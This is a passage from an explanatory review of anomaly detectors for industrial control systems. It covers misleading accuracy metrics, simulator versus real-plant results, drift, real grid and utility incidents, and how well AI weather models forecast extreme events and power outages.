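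The number of attacks caught can overstate how well a detector works. The support vector machine, an older machine-learning method, caught the most attacks in the table because it flagged nearly everything. Even at a low false-positive rate, some catches are luck. When Koistinen and colleagues gave their model only summaries of network traffic, it caught nine attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but its alarms consistently pointed to the wrong controllers. When it used the physical readings, 15 of its 20 alarms pointed to the device under attack or one that the attack directly affected.

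Point adjustment combines the faults of both ways of counting. Under this rule, if a detector flags any moment of an attack, the researcher counts every moment of that attack as flagged and then calculates F1 as usual. The argument for it is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator. But a detector that flags moments at random, each with probability f, will hit an attack of L moments at least once with probability

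1 − (1 − f)^L

If f is 1% and the attack lasts 1,000 moments, the probability is 99.996%. For an attack of 100 moments it is still 63%.

Suppose attacks lasting 1,000 moments each make up 12% of a dataset. Without point adjustment, the random detector, which doesn't use the data, flags 1% of the attack moments and has a precision of 12%, so its F1 is about 0.02. With point adjustment, its detection rate rises to nearly 100%. Its precision rises to 93%, because the ten or so flags in each attack now count as 1,000 correct ones, while a false flag still counts as one. Its F1 is then 0.96.

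Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that point adjustment can inflate scores and distort comparisons between methods. Researchers have since become more careful, and Shi and colleagues, who note the problem, do not use point adjustment. Readers who see a very high F1 in a paper on attack detection should check whether the researchers used it. The number of attacks caught and the number of false alarms a day together give an operator the same practical information without the distortion.

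### From a simulated chemical plant to real ones

In 2023, Hartung and colleagues compared 27 methods on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, and all of them had an F1 score above 0.90. One of them was an untrained neural network included as a baseline, and it ranked in the upper half.

Eight of the 27 methods, including the untrained network, scored exactly 0.9333. A detector that flags every moment would get this score if seven-eighths of them were faulty. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests several methods did no better on this measure than an alarm that is always on. Hartung and colleagues suspected that the artificial data explained the high scores and expected real data to be harder.

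The following year, members of the group tested 22 of the methods on a small distillation plant in their laboratory and reported the results in *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data* (Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues, 2024). The plant had 17 sensors and ran on plain water, which made it safe to operate unattended. BeatGAN, the top method on the simulator, fell from an F1 of 0.97 to 0.22. MTAD-GAT, which had ranked 21st of the 22 on the simulator, came first with 0.91, and the runner-up scored 0.65. The untrained network scored 0.20, and eight trained ones scored lower.

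Some of this fall may be due to rarer faults rather than to real equipment, because F1 depends on how common faults are. A detector that flags every moment as faulty scores 0.93 if seven in eight moments are faulty, but only 0.20 if one in nine is. But rarer faults would not explain why the ranking changed so much, or why some networks did worse with training than without it. Muraleedharan and colleagues suggest that there was too little training data, about 5,000 time steps in all. Many plants have much more data than that.

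The largest comparison so far is *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), by Hartung, Muraleedharan, Kloft and Burger. They tested 30 methods, 26 of them neural networks, on data from two pilot-plant processes at the Technical University of Munich. One separates butanol from water and the other purifies a group of synthetic ethers. Average scores were again far below what methods usually score on the simulator. No method was consistently best, and the ranking depended on both the process and the measure of accuracy.

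Arweiler and colleagues found something similar with a plant that distils one batch at a time. Methods that had done very well on the simulator did very poorly in preliminary tests. Researchers now have better data in *NoBOOM*, a public collection that includes the pilot-plant recordings and labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

### The Argonne experiment

The pilot-plant studies tested detectors on faults rather than attacks, and the faults differed between plants, so a detector might have scored lower on the real plant only because the faults there were harder to detect. Blakely's experiment at Argonne, published in October 2026, avoids this problem by using the same simulated attacks on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and the sodium test loop. He also compared the detectors at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for most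 of them, rather than by F1 score.

Blakely wrote nine disturbances based on an analysis of how the loop's control system could go wrong. Each refers to instruments by their role, such as a flow reading or a pump command, so the same code can run on two plants that share no equipment. The code alters a recording of normal operation by an amount that depends on the instrument's normal range, and the detector has to tell the altered moments from the normal ones. Two disturbances need equipment that the simulated plant lacks.

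Each disturbance has four levels of severity. The main results use the second level, where readings often move well outside their normal variation but never leave the permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off. The 11 detectors include four classical methods, such as PCA, and two neural networks, an autoencoder and a forecasting network. The other five look for broken relations between instruments. The table gives the share of altered moments that the best classical method and the better neural network flagged.

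| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Noisier, less precise sensors | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Related readings moved together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Artificial oscillation in the flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
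| Small setpoint changes, as if by an operator | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several temperature sensors moved together | not possible | 100% | not possible | 12% |
| Sensors frozen at an unusual value | not possible | 100% | not possible | 10% |

The best classical method caught essentially every altered moment in seven of the nine disturbances on the real plant. The neural networks never caught more than 12% of the altered moments there, although they had caught at least 89% in two of the simulated disturbances. No detector caught the replayed data on either plant.

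The classical methods did almost as well on the real plant as on the simulator, except on the flow oscillation attack, where their detection rate fell from 100% to 6%. An operator relying on the simulator results would have had no warning of this drop and would have bought a detector that barely works against that attack.

The 100% figures also make the classical methods look somewhat better than they are. Blakely picked the best method separately for each row, so the method may differ between rows, but an operator has to choose one before an attack. Blakely also picked from four classical methods but only two neural networks.

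A detector can expose an attack even if it flags only a small share of the attack's duration. If it makes one decision every 30 seconds and flags 12% of an hour-long attack, it would raise about 14 flags, which an operator might well notice. At 1%, it would raise about one, which would look like a false alarm.

Blakely's neural networks might have done better if he had tuned them for each plant. He chose their settings once, partly to keep the comparison equal, whereas Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of a single autoencoder. But Muraleedharan and colleagues tuned each of their networks for up to 24 hours, and most still did badly.

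Simulation may not have caused the difference. The simulated plant was a chemical plant with 53 channels, while the real one was cooled by sodium and had 143. Blakely therefore says the experiment cannot separate the effect of simulation from that of the process. Running the same disturbances on a simulator of the sodium loop would separate the two.

The test data also came from the same period as the training data, so each detector had been trained on the normal version of the readings that Blakely later altered. He did not measure how much this affected the results, and the effect may be larger for neural networks, which fit their training data more closely. The experiment therefore shows how well the detectors recognise altered readings from the period they were trained on, but not how well they would do six months later.

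The simulated attacks were also simpler than real ones because Blakely altered data that had already been recorded, so no controller reacted to a false valve command and no downstream reading changed in response. The missing reactions could make an attack easier or harder to detect. An attacker who knows which detector a plant uses will be harder to catch than any of these tests suggest.

Blakely warns against concluding that statistical methods are better in general. The sodium loop ran at steady state in 96.4% of the recorded segments. PCA suits such a plant because the usual relations between readings barely change. He expects neural networks to do better in a plant that often switches between products or operating modes, though he has not tested this.

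Blakely's results also partly conflict with the pilot-plant benchmark on whether test rankings are useful. In his experiment, a detector that did relatively well on one plant tended to do relatively well on the other, though about 22% of detector pairs changed places at the 0.1% rate. The link is weak. It is statistically significant when he pools all four degrees of severity, but not when he uses only the second. Rankings varied more between two disturbances on the same plant than between the two plants. That may explain why the pilot-plant rankings were so unstable, since each of those plants had different faults. It also gives operators a reason to test a detector on many kinds of attack before worrying about which plant the test data came from.

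### Drift

A detector can become less accurate even at the plant where it was trained, because sensors age, technicians replace parts, and engineers change how the process runs. This loss of accuracy is called drift, and it can also happen when the weather or attackers' behavior no longer resembles the training data.

Koistinen and colleagues trained a detector on SWaT's 2015 data, with a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On normal data from 2017 the rate was about 1%, or three to four false alarms an hour, and the same few sensors kept causing them. When the researchers reset the threshold using the 2017 data, the rate returned to its target, but the detector could no longer find the attacks recorded in 2019. Retraining the detector on the 2017 data gave the same result. The researchers suspect that someone had changed the testbed's configuration in the meantime. The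 2019 recordings cover only a few hours and about a dozen attacks, so they are weak evidence about detection, but the rise in false alarms is clear.

Drift can also be much faster. Shi and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds so that 1% of the normal training data exceeded them. On the SWaT test data, recorded only days later, four of the five detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal moments. The fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3%. All five monitored the same plant, so the false alarm rate depended on what each detector had learned as normal.

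### Which part of the detector failed

A false-positive rate of 80% could mean that the detector's model of normal operation is out of date, that its predictions don't separate attacks from normal operation, or that its threshold is set wrong. Each problem needs a different fix, and Shi and colleagues developed a procedure to tell them apart.

They begin with the detector's prediction errors. At each moment the detector has p errors, which form a list r. From normal training data they calculate the average errors, μ, and a table, Σ, of how the errors vary together. They then compute

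e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

If the errors are unrelated to each other, e is half the sum of their squares, with each error measured in standard deviations from its average. While the plant behaves as it did in training, e averages p/2, where p is the number of errors. Shi and colleagues therefore divide e by p/2, take the median for each hour and then take the median of those hourly values. A result near 1 means that what the detector learned as normal still fits. They keep the detector's version of normal if the result is below 3 and recommend considering an update if it is above 10. For one detector, a neural network called GDN, the result was 0.9 on HAI, about 8,700 on SWaT and about 78 million on WADI.

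They tested this with five detectors on three datasets, for 15 combinations. Each update recalculated μ and Σ from a recent 12-hour window, and the software paused updates when there were many alarms. Updating made the detector worse in all eight combinations where the rule was to keep the old values, and helped in four of the other seven. The average AUROC, a ranking measure on which random guessing scores 0.5, was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with updates everywhere and 0.809 with updates only where the rule called for them.

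The SWaT detectors needed different repairs. NSIBF needed only a new threshold. Basing it on recent scores cut the false-positive rate from about 80% to 3.3%, while the detector still flagged 71% of attack moments. The same change left GDN with a false-positive rate of 10.4% and a detection rate of only 16%. Updating GDN's reference data for normal operation worked better, with a false-positive rate of 1.3% and a detection rate of 35%. TranAD ranked attack moments no better than chance, whatever the researchers did to its threshold or reference data. When they excluded the ten-hour attack, updating the reference data did improve TranAD, so that attack accounts for part of the failure.

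A detector that predicts normal operation better does not necessarily find more attacks. Shi and colleagues cut GDN's average squared prediction error on normal HAI data by 27%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate then fell from 67% to 50% when they recalculated μ and Σ for the improved model, but rose to 72% when they kept the old values. A supplier who reports only a lower prediction error has therefore not shown that the product detects more attacks.

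The procedure is still a research tool. The update rule uses a complete recording after the event, and some other checks need labelled attacks. On short batch processes from *NoBOOM*, updating helped in only 5 of the 17 recordings where the rule called for it.

### Attacks in the training data

Updating a detector also carries a risk, because it may learn to treat an ongoing attack as normal. When Shi and colleagues updated GDN every hour without pausing for alarms, it partly learned SWaT's ten-hour attack as normal, and its AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.771. Pausing the updates recovered most of the loss.

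The same thing can happen before a detector goes into service, if an intruder is already in the plant or someone mislabels an old recording. Ozbek and colleagues measured the effect on 11 detectors by adding attack readings to SWaT's normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its original size. At one reading a second, 1% is about 46 minutes of attack readings added to just over three days of normal ones.

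This small amount sharply lowered the F1 scores of several of the best detectors. An autoencoder that processes sequences had the highest F1 on clean data, 0.88, but fell to 0.44. A nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.85 to 0.34. It scores each reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training reading, so five similar attack readings in the training data are enough to make the next one look normal. PCA started at 0.81 and lost at most 0.05, probably because a few thousand readings hardly change the directions it calculates from hundreds of thousands. An isolation forest lost nothing, though its F1 on clean data was only 0.73.

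The test probably exaggerates the danger for the nearest-neighbour detector. Ozbek and colleagues split the attack readings at random, so the ones they added to the training data often came from the same attacks as those in the test, perhaps only seconds apart. An attack under way during training would hide a later one only if the two looked similar. But the test also favoured the detectors, because the researchers set every threshold with clean, labelled attack data, which a plant with contaminated records is unlikely to have. They also used only one dataset. Random noise in the training data did little harm, but they tried only one level of it.

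If operators never retrain a detector, changes in the plant may overwhelm them with false alarms. If they retrain it automatically on recent data, it may learn to treat an attack as normal. Engineers can reduce the second risk by checking recent data against maintenance records before using it, and by running the old model alongside the new one for a few weeks. If only the old model raises alarms, they should find out whether the plant's normal operation has changed or the new model has learned to ignore an attack.

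## How were real attacks noticed, and what happens when the detector fails?

In the best-documented recent cases, plant staff, government agencies and fixed rules detected the attacks, and no official account credits a learned detector. This doesn't prove that learned detectors fail in practice, because many of the victims may not have had one and publicly known attacks are an unusual sample.

### Poland, December 2025

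On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Their only aim was destruction, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team.

At the farms, the attackers came in through firewalls that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. They then used factory-default passwords to wreck the controllers through which grid companies supervise the farms. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. CERT Polska mentions no detector at any of the farms, but the attackers had left signs. Three weeks before the attack, they changed the settings of an operator's computer and added a firewall rule named "Microsoft Update" to let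 their connections through. On 25 December they scanned the network and tried passwords at every farm that used one brand of controller.

The heating plant had endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which monitors what programs do on each computer. On the morning of the attack, the intruders used the plant's own administration tools to distribute DynoWiper, a program that overwrites files with random data. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but the EDR detected it with canary files, decoys that trigger an alert when a program starts to change them. DynoWiper was already running on more than 100 machines, where the EDR stopped the overwriting. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly modified version, which also failed.

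Canary-file detection uses a fixed rule, not a learned model. Almost nothing legitimate alters a decoy, so false alarms are rare, which Axelsson's arithmetic suggests is why the method works well. A single alert can therefore justify blocking a program without waiting for a person. The rule also doesn't depend on what the malware looks like, so rewriting the malware doesn't help the attacker. Essentially the same malware ran on an operator's computer at one of the farms and damaged its data, but CERT Polska does not report whether that computer had an EDR.

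The EDR did much less against the earlier intrusion. Intruders had been active in the plant's network since some time between March and May. About a month after they reached the server that manages staff accounts, the EDR flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords from a computer's memory. In July the intruders still copied the entire accounts database. A study that counted flagged moments would nonetheless score that alert as a success.

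Much of the intruders' activity resembled ordinary work. They used the same remote-desktop connections as the staff, relied partly on tools built into Windows, and in the spring kept mostly to business hours. In December they also started a server from a separate copy of Linux, where the EDR was presumably not running, and overwrote parts of the server's disks. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both the spring and December activity.

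### An attack that looked like a contractor's mistake

At about 7 a.m. on the same day, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. Staff began repairs within about half an hour, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant blamed the contractors' engineers and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. It investigated for more than three months and published its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* in August 2026.

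The plant's first guess was reasonable given what its staff knew. Suppose that when contractors are at work, a mistake by them is 1,000 times as likely as a cyberattack to stop a turbine. Someone who knows only that contractors are at work should blame them. With the same plant readings, someone who also knows that attackers are hitting energy sites across the country that morning might think an attack 1,000 times as likely as on an ordinary day, which would make the two explanations equally probable.

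The attackers had reached the heating plant through a wind farm. From the wind farm's firewall they got to a mobile router on a private data network, which the grid company used to communicate with such sites. Through that network they reached a controller at the plant that still had its default password. They scanned the private network from 18 December, searched the plant's own network on Sunday 21 December, and connected to three Siemens controllers on Christmas Day. On 29 December, according to plant staff, the Siemens controllers were in stop mode and locked with a password.

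The intruders therefore had eleven days in which a detector might have caught them. OT networks suit anomaly detection because their traffic is regular, and a controller that suddenly starts scanning other machines clearly stands out. CERT Polska mentions no alert at this plant before the turbine stopped. It now advises operators to monitor the link to such private networks for unusual traffic.

Because staff treated the event as a fault, they reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The attackers were still in the network at the time and stayed until about 10:10. They then damaged the controller they had used as a gateway and reset the devices behind it. One router ran older software that kept its event log through a reset, and investigators could not have reconstructed the attack without that log, according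 to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska still does not know how the attackers obtained that router's password or exactly what they did to the controllers on Christmas Day.

The event was less hidden than that headline suggests. *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that Poland's prime minister had said in January that attackers hit two heat and power plants.

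Experts also disagreed about who was responsible. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska linked the first group of attacks to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group. The Record reports that a formal attribution to the FSB followed in July, but CERT Polska's follow-up does not name a culprit for the second plant.

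### A warning from outside

The electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned that it had been hacked when the FBI called shortly before Thanksgiving in 2023. Dragos, which helped with the response and published a case study in 2025, said the intrusion lasted more than 300 days. It linked the intruders to Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state. They had taken information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid, but Dragos reported no disruption of power or water.

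The utility was already installing Dragos's monitoring equipment when the FBI called, and the utility then sped up the installation. The equipment helped trace how the intruders had moved between machines, but it did not discover the intrusion. Dragos sells the equipment, and its account does not show how much learned models contributed compared with its analysts and their lists of known attack methods. Dragos also does not explain how the FBI knew about the intrusion.

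Wiping computers eventually exposes an attacker, but copying documents may never do so. The Littleton intruders were also already inside the network before most of the monitoring equipment was installed, so a detector trained there could have learned to treat their connections as normal.

### Attack or fault?

Oldsmar, Florida, may be an example of the opposite mistake to the one at the second Polish plant. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the city's water plant reported that someone had taken control of his cursor. The setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, had risen from about 100 parts per million to 11,100, and he quickly lowered it. Three days later the county sheriff announced a cyberattack. CISA and other US agencies then issued a joint warning that described an intrusion, probably through remote-access software.

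In 2023 the former city manager said that the employee had probably caused the change himself. The FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion was responsible, but it did not find that there was none, so the cause remains unsettled. In either case, a person noticed the change within minutes without help from a learned detector. So few attacks on water plants are known that including or excluding Oldsmar can noticeably change any statistic about them.

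The US air traffic outage of November 2026 has a better public record of how officials reached their conclusions. At about 3:30 p.m. on Friday 13 November, radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the country's 22 en route control centres, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Controllers noticed the trouble when they began to receive inconsistent data. The official statements do not mention a machine-learning detector.

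| Date | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Homeland Security secretary | Apparently mechanical, but an attack not ruled out |
| 14 November | Transportation secretary, FAA administrator | Probably not an attack; perhaps the router, its configuration or its installation |
| 15 November | FAA | About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, possibly from sites in Texas and Arkansas |
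| 30 November | L3Harris, the network contractor | Two incompatible types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre |
| 1 December | FAA administrator | A fault in a fibre line, and a technician who forced the installation through |

On the first evening, Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin said he doubted that the FAA outage was an attack. The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage* reports his reasons: nobody had claimed responsibility, there was no suspicious online chatter, and investigators had found no traces of an intruder. This pointed to a fault, but it was not strong evidence so early on. If half of all attacks produce no visible trace or claim in the first few hours, and faults never produce either, the absence of both only halves the odds of an attack. The attack on the second Polish plant also looked like a fault at first,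 and the attackers were erasing their traces.

The surge reported by AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* works out at 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, which should produce a high anomaly score on a network that normally sees few. But attackers also flood networks with junk traffic to disable them, so a detector on the FAA's network would have flagged the traffic as abnormal without showing whether anyone intended it.

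The technicians didn't need to know the cause to restore service. L3Harris cut off both suspect sites, and engineers disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Isolating the source of a flood of traffic helps whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty router. Resetting a controller, as the Polish staff did, also restores service either way, but if there was an attack, it destroys evidence and may leave the attacker inside. If the delay is safe, copying the logs before a reset preserves evidence in case the fault turns out to be an attack.

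The later explanations place the blame differently. L3Harris emphasised the incompatible routers, while FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the contractor's technician had failed to install the device in October, returned on 13 November, and forced the installation through without knowing that the fibre line was faulty. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes his account as the result of a preliminary analysis. Both the agency and its contractor have reasons to prefer their own version. It took 18 days to get from "apparently mechanical" to a specific sequence of events, even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

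### When the monitoring itself fails

Monitoring can fail while the danger grows. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The software used fixed rules, not machine learning. The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated that day's blackout found that operators did not realise for more than an hour that their alarms had stopped. During that time, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped. The line failures spread soon after 4 p.m. and cut power to about 50 million people.

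The software's maker later traced the fault to a race condition, an error that occurs only when two processes use the same data at the wrong moment. Such errors can go unnoticed through years of normal operation. The task force put much of the blame on FirstEnergy's procedures. Its computer staff received an automatic page when a server failed. They restarted the server but did not check with the control room that the alarms worked again. Operators at a neighbouring utility had phoned about a tripped line, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and discounted the call.

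Their mistake is easy to understand, because silence in a control room usually means that all is well. (On pipelines and railways, staff have also misread alarms that were working.) A learned detector that raises one alarm a week carries a similar risk, because nobody will be surprised by a few quiet days after its data feed freezes. Blakely's change-point detector even gave frozen sensors lower anomaly scores than healthy ones. The usual safeguard is a heartbeat, a test signal sent at short intervals, with a separate system that raises an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive. A stronger version feeds the detector a known abnormal reading and checks that an alarm reaches the operator's screen.

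CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was obvious at once. The company makes Falcon, an EDR product like the one that stopped the wiper in Poland. That morning it sent out new instructions for recognising suspicious behaviour, and Windows computers that loaded them crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling systems were slow to recover.

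Although Falcon also uses machine learning, this was an ordinary programming error. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the new instructions referred to 21 input values, while the program supplied only 20. Earlier instructions had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it, and tests did not reveal the mismatch. The file of 19 July was the first to require a specific value in that field, and the program tried to read memory it should not have. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

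### One supplier, many operators

Suppose ten utilities each lose their monitoring on one day in 1,000. If they use ten unrelated products, one of them will have a failure about every 100 days, but all ten will practically never fail together. If they share one product and every failure comes from that product, all ten will lose their monitoring on the same day, once every 1,000 days. Each utility loses its monitoring equally often in both cases, so a reliability figure for a single customer would be identical.

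But society is worse off, because operators in trouble depend on their neighbours. In 2003 another utility could see that a line had tripped and telephone FirstEnergy about it. If both companies had lost the same alarm software at once, neither could have warned the other. They would also have competed for the same repair technicians.

Security software is especially prone to such failures because its suppliers need to update every customer quickly. A new attack may spread within hours, so a customer who spends a week testing an update is unprotected against that attack in the meantime. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release this kind of file in stages and to give customers more control over when they receive it. If a supplier sends an update to 1% of machines and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, the other customers are protected an hour later, but a fault that appears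 immediately reaches only that 1%. A fault that takes several days to appear would still reach everyone.

Shared equipment also helps attackers. Every Polish farm that CERT Polska investigated had the same make of firewall and the same family of Moxa devices, which connect older equipment to the network. The Moxa devices all had default passwords, and the attackers disabled every one they could reach. They used the same method at the second heating plant, where the timing of the commands indicated a script. A shared learned detector could create the same problem, since an attacker who found a disturbance the detector didn't recognise could try it on every customer.

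### The attacks nobody counts

The cases above are not a fair sample of attacks. A destructive attack may become public because something breaks. An attack that a detector stops on its first day usually stays private, because the operator has no damage to explain and may not want to reveal how its defences work. Undetected intrusions are also missing from the sample.

Public cases cannot show how often learned detectors catch attacks. Suppose there were 100 attacks, and the only ten made public had all been noticed by people or fixed rules. The learned detectors' detection rate would be 90% if they had stopped the other 90 without publicity, and zero if nobody had ever found those 90, but the public record would be the same. Suppliers' announcements do not solve this problem, because suppliers choose which successes to publicise and outsiders often cannot check the claims, as with Darktrace's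 unnamed water organisation.

Which attacks become known also depends on luck and attackers' mistakes. According to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian report on a Financial Times analysis, hackers linked to Russia attacked the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, and the attack might have led to a major accident if their malware had not unexpectedly shut the plant down. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted there, says that major powers spend much of their effort building tools for future use, so outsiders see only the tools that have been used. A detector that performs well against known attacks may therefore never have been tested against the most capable attackers.

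Reporting rules can partly correct this bias. Investigators learned of the second Polish attack only because the plant voluntarily reported what it thought was a contractor's error, and CERT Polska argues that operators should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents. The Record contrasts this with the narrower reporting duties in NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity law. Most of the extra reports would concern ordinary faults, so the agency receiving them would face the same base-rate problem as a detector and would need enough investigators to pick out the few attacks.

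## How well do models forecast emergencies in extreme conditions?

AI models now forecast some kinds of record-breaking weather at least as well as physics-based models. Forecasts of the resulting damage are less reliable. In a recent test of forecasts of US power outages, ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained fewer than half of them during hurricanes. The equations usually used to predict wildfire spread come from laboratory experiments in much lighter winds than those that drove the Los Angeles fires of January 2025.

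### From weather to damage

Most emergency forecasts use two models in sequence. The first predicts the weather. The second, trained on past records of weather and damage, uses that prediction to estimate the probability of damage at a given place and time. PG&E's fire forecast multiplies the probabilities that the weather causes an outage, that the outage starts a fire, and that the fire grows. Errors can compound across these steps. If each of the three probabilities were 20% too low, their product would be 49% too low.

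Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast Lead Time and the Timing of Crew Deployment*, used AI weather forecasts to predict power outages in 2,491 US counties. The forecasts came from GraphCast and FourCastNet, two models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric motion. For each county and six-hour window, the researchers combined 37 weather quantities, forecast 24, 48, 72 or 120 hours ahead, with 28 quantities describing the land surface, such as soil moisture, snow and tree cover. A separate model, built from decision trees, then estimated the probability of an outage event, which they defined as at least 5% of a county's homes losing power for at least a day. They trained this model on data from 2022, tuned it on 2023 and tested it on 2024.

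The researchers scored the model by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of listed counties that had outages as a user works down from the most likely county. Outage events made up 2.27% of the county windows in the test year, so random guessing would score 2.27%. A forecast based only on each county's past outage rate scored 4.7%, while the full model scored 12.1% a day ahead and 6.5% five days ahead. Even the five-day forecast therefore contained some information beyond past outage rates, but most high-ranked counties had no outage.

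A damage model can correct some errors in the weather forecast, but not one that puts a storm in the wrong county. The AI models typically forecast winds 8.5% too low, and a damage model trained on those forecasts can learn to treat a predicted 40 mph as a little more than 40.

It also cannot use information that the forecast leaves out. Neither AI model's archive includes gusts, the brief peaks that bring down branches. To see how much this mattered, Golkar and colleagues built simpler models that used only wind. Replacing the forecast winds with the best estimate made afterwards raised the score by about 15%, while adding gusts raised it by about 33%. The missing gusts therefore did more harm than the errors in the wind. (These simple models scored little better than the county averages, and a real gust forecast would contain errors of its own.)

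### AI weather models and broken records

Many AI weather models underestimate the severity of extreme weather because their training minimises the average squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees, the forecast that minimises this error is 35, so the model never predicts 40. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one way the weather could develop, so it might predict 40, which could be a correct warning or a false alarm.

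Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with the main physics-based model of ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. They tested the models on heat, cold and wind in 2022 that broke the records of 1979–2017. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, while the physics-based model mostly erred by predicting records that did not happen. Which type of model performed better depended on how the researchers scored these two errors.

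Suppose the record is 38 degrees. A forecast of 37 when the temperature reaches 39 is a missed event, and a forecast of 39 when it reaches 37 is a false alarm. Both are off by two degrees. If the researchers score only the days on which a record was broken, the missed event adds 2² = 4 penalty points and the false alarm adds none. Under another measure they used, which is based on errors above the record on all days, the missed event adds 1 point and the false alarm adds 3. The physics-based model tended to do better under the first kind of scoring, and the AI models generally did better under the second.

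This explains much of the conflict between earlier studies. Zhang and colleagues had concluded earlier in 2026 that physics-based models were better at forecasting record-breaking events, but they scored only the cases in which a record was broken. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster scored this way does best by predicting disaster every day. A utility could not use such a forecast because it has to pay for the false alarms.

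The AI models' weakness may also be fairly easy to fix. Biegert and colleagues found that the differences in score came mainly from poor calibration, and much less from an inability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones. A user with enough past forecasts can correct poor calibration statistically. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied such a correction to both types of model before comparing them. AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including record-breaking ones. But the method fits its correction to the same data it uses to score the forecasts, so it measures their potential rather than actual skill.

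Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent different ways the weather could develop. If 15 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble predict a record, the forecast probability is 30%. If the ensemble is calibrated, a record occurs in about 30% of the cases where it gives that probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It also tests a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

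| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member predicted | Records observed for every 100 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 94–96 |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 9–17% | about 97 |

The last column compares the number of records broken with the number expected from adding up the forecast probabilities three days ahead. The physics ensemble predicted too few records, its corrected version predicted too many, and both AI ensembles came close to the right total. Users should look at both columns, because the corrected ensemble missed few records partly by predicting too many.

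Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would fall short of some records, because the second column counts only days that turned out exceptionally hot. The study also covers only one year and one hazard, heat. Heat strains transformers and rails, but wind brings down more lines. Golkar and colleagues used single AI forecasts, not ensembles, so their outage model did not benefit from the improvement Wessel and colleagues measured.

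### Ranges that fail in hurricanes

A utility preparing for a storm wants to know how likely an outage is and how large it might be. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome a stated share of the time, such as 90%. Conformal prediction builds that range from a model's past errors.

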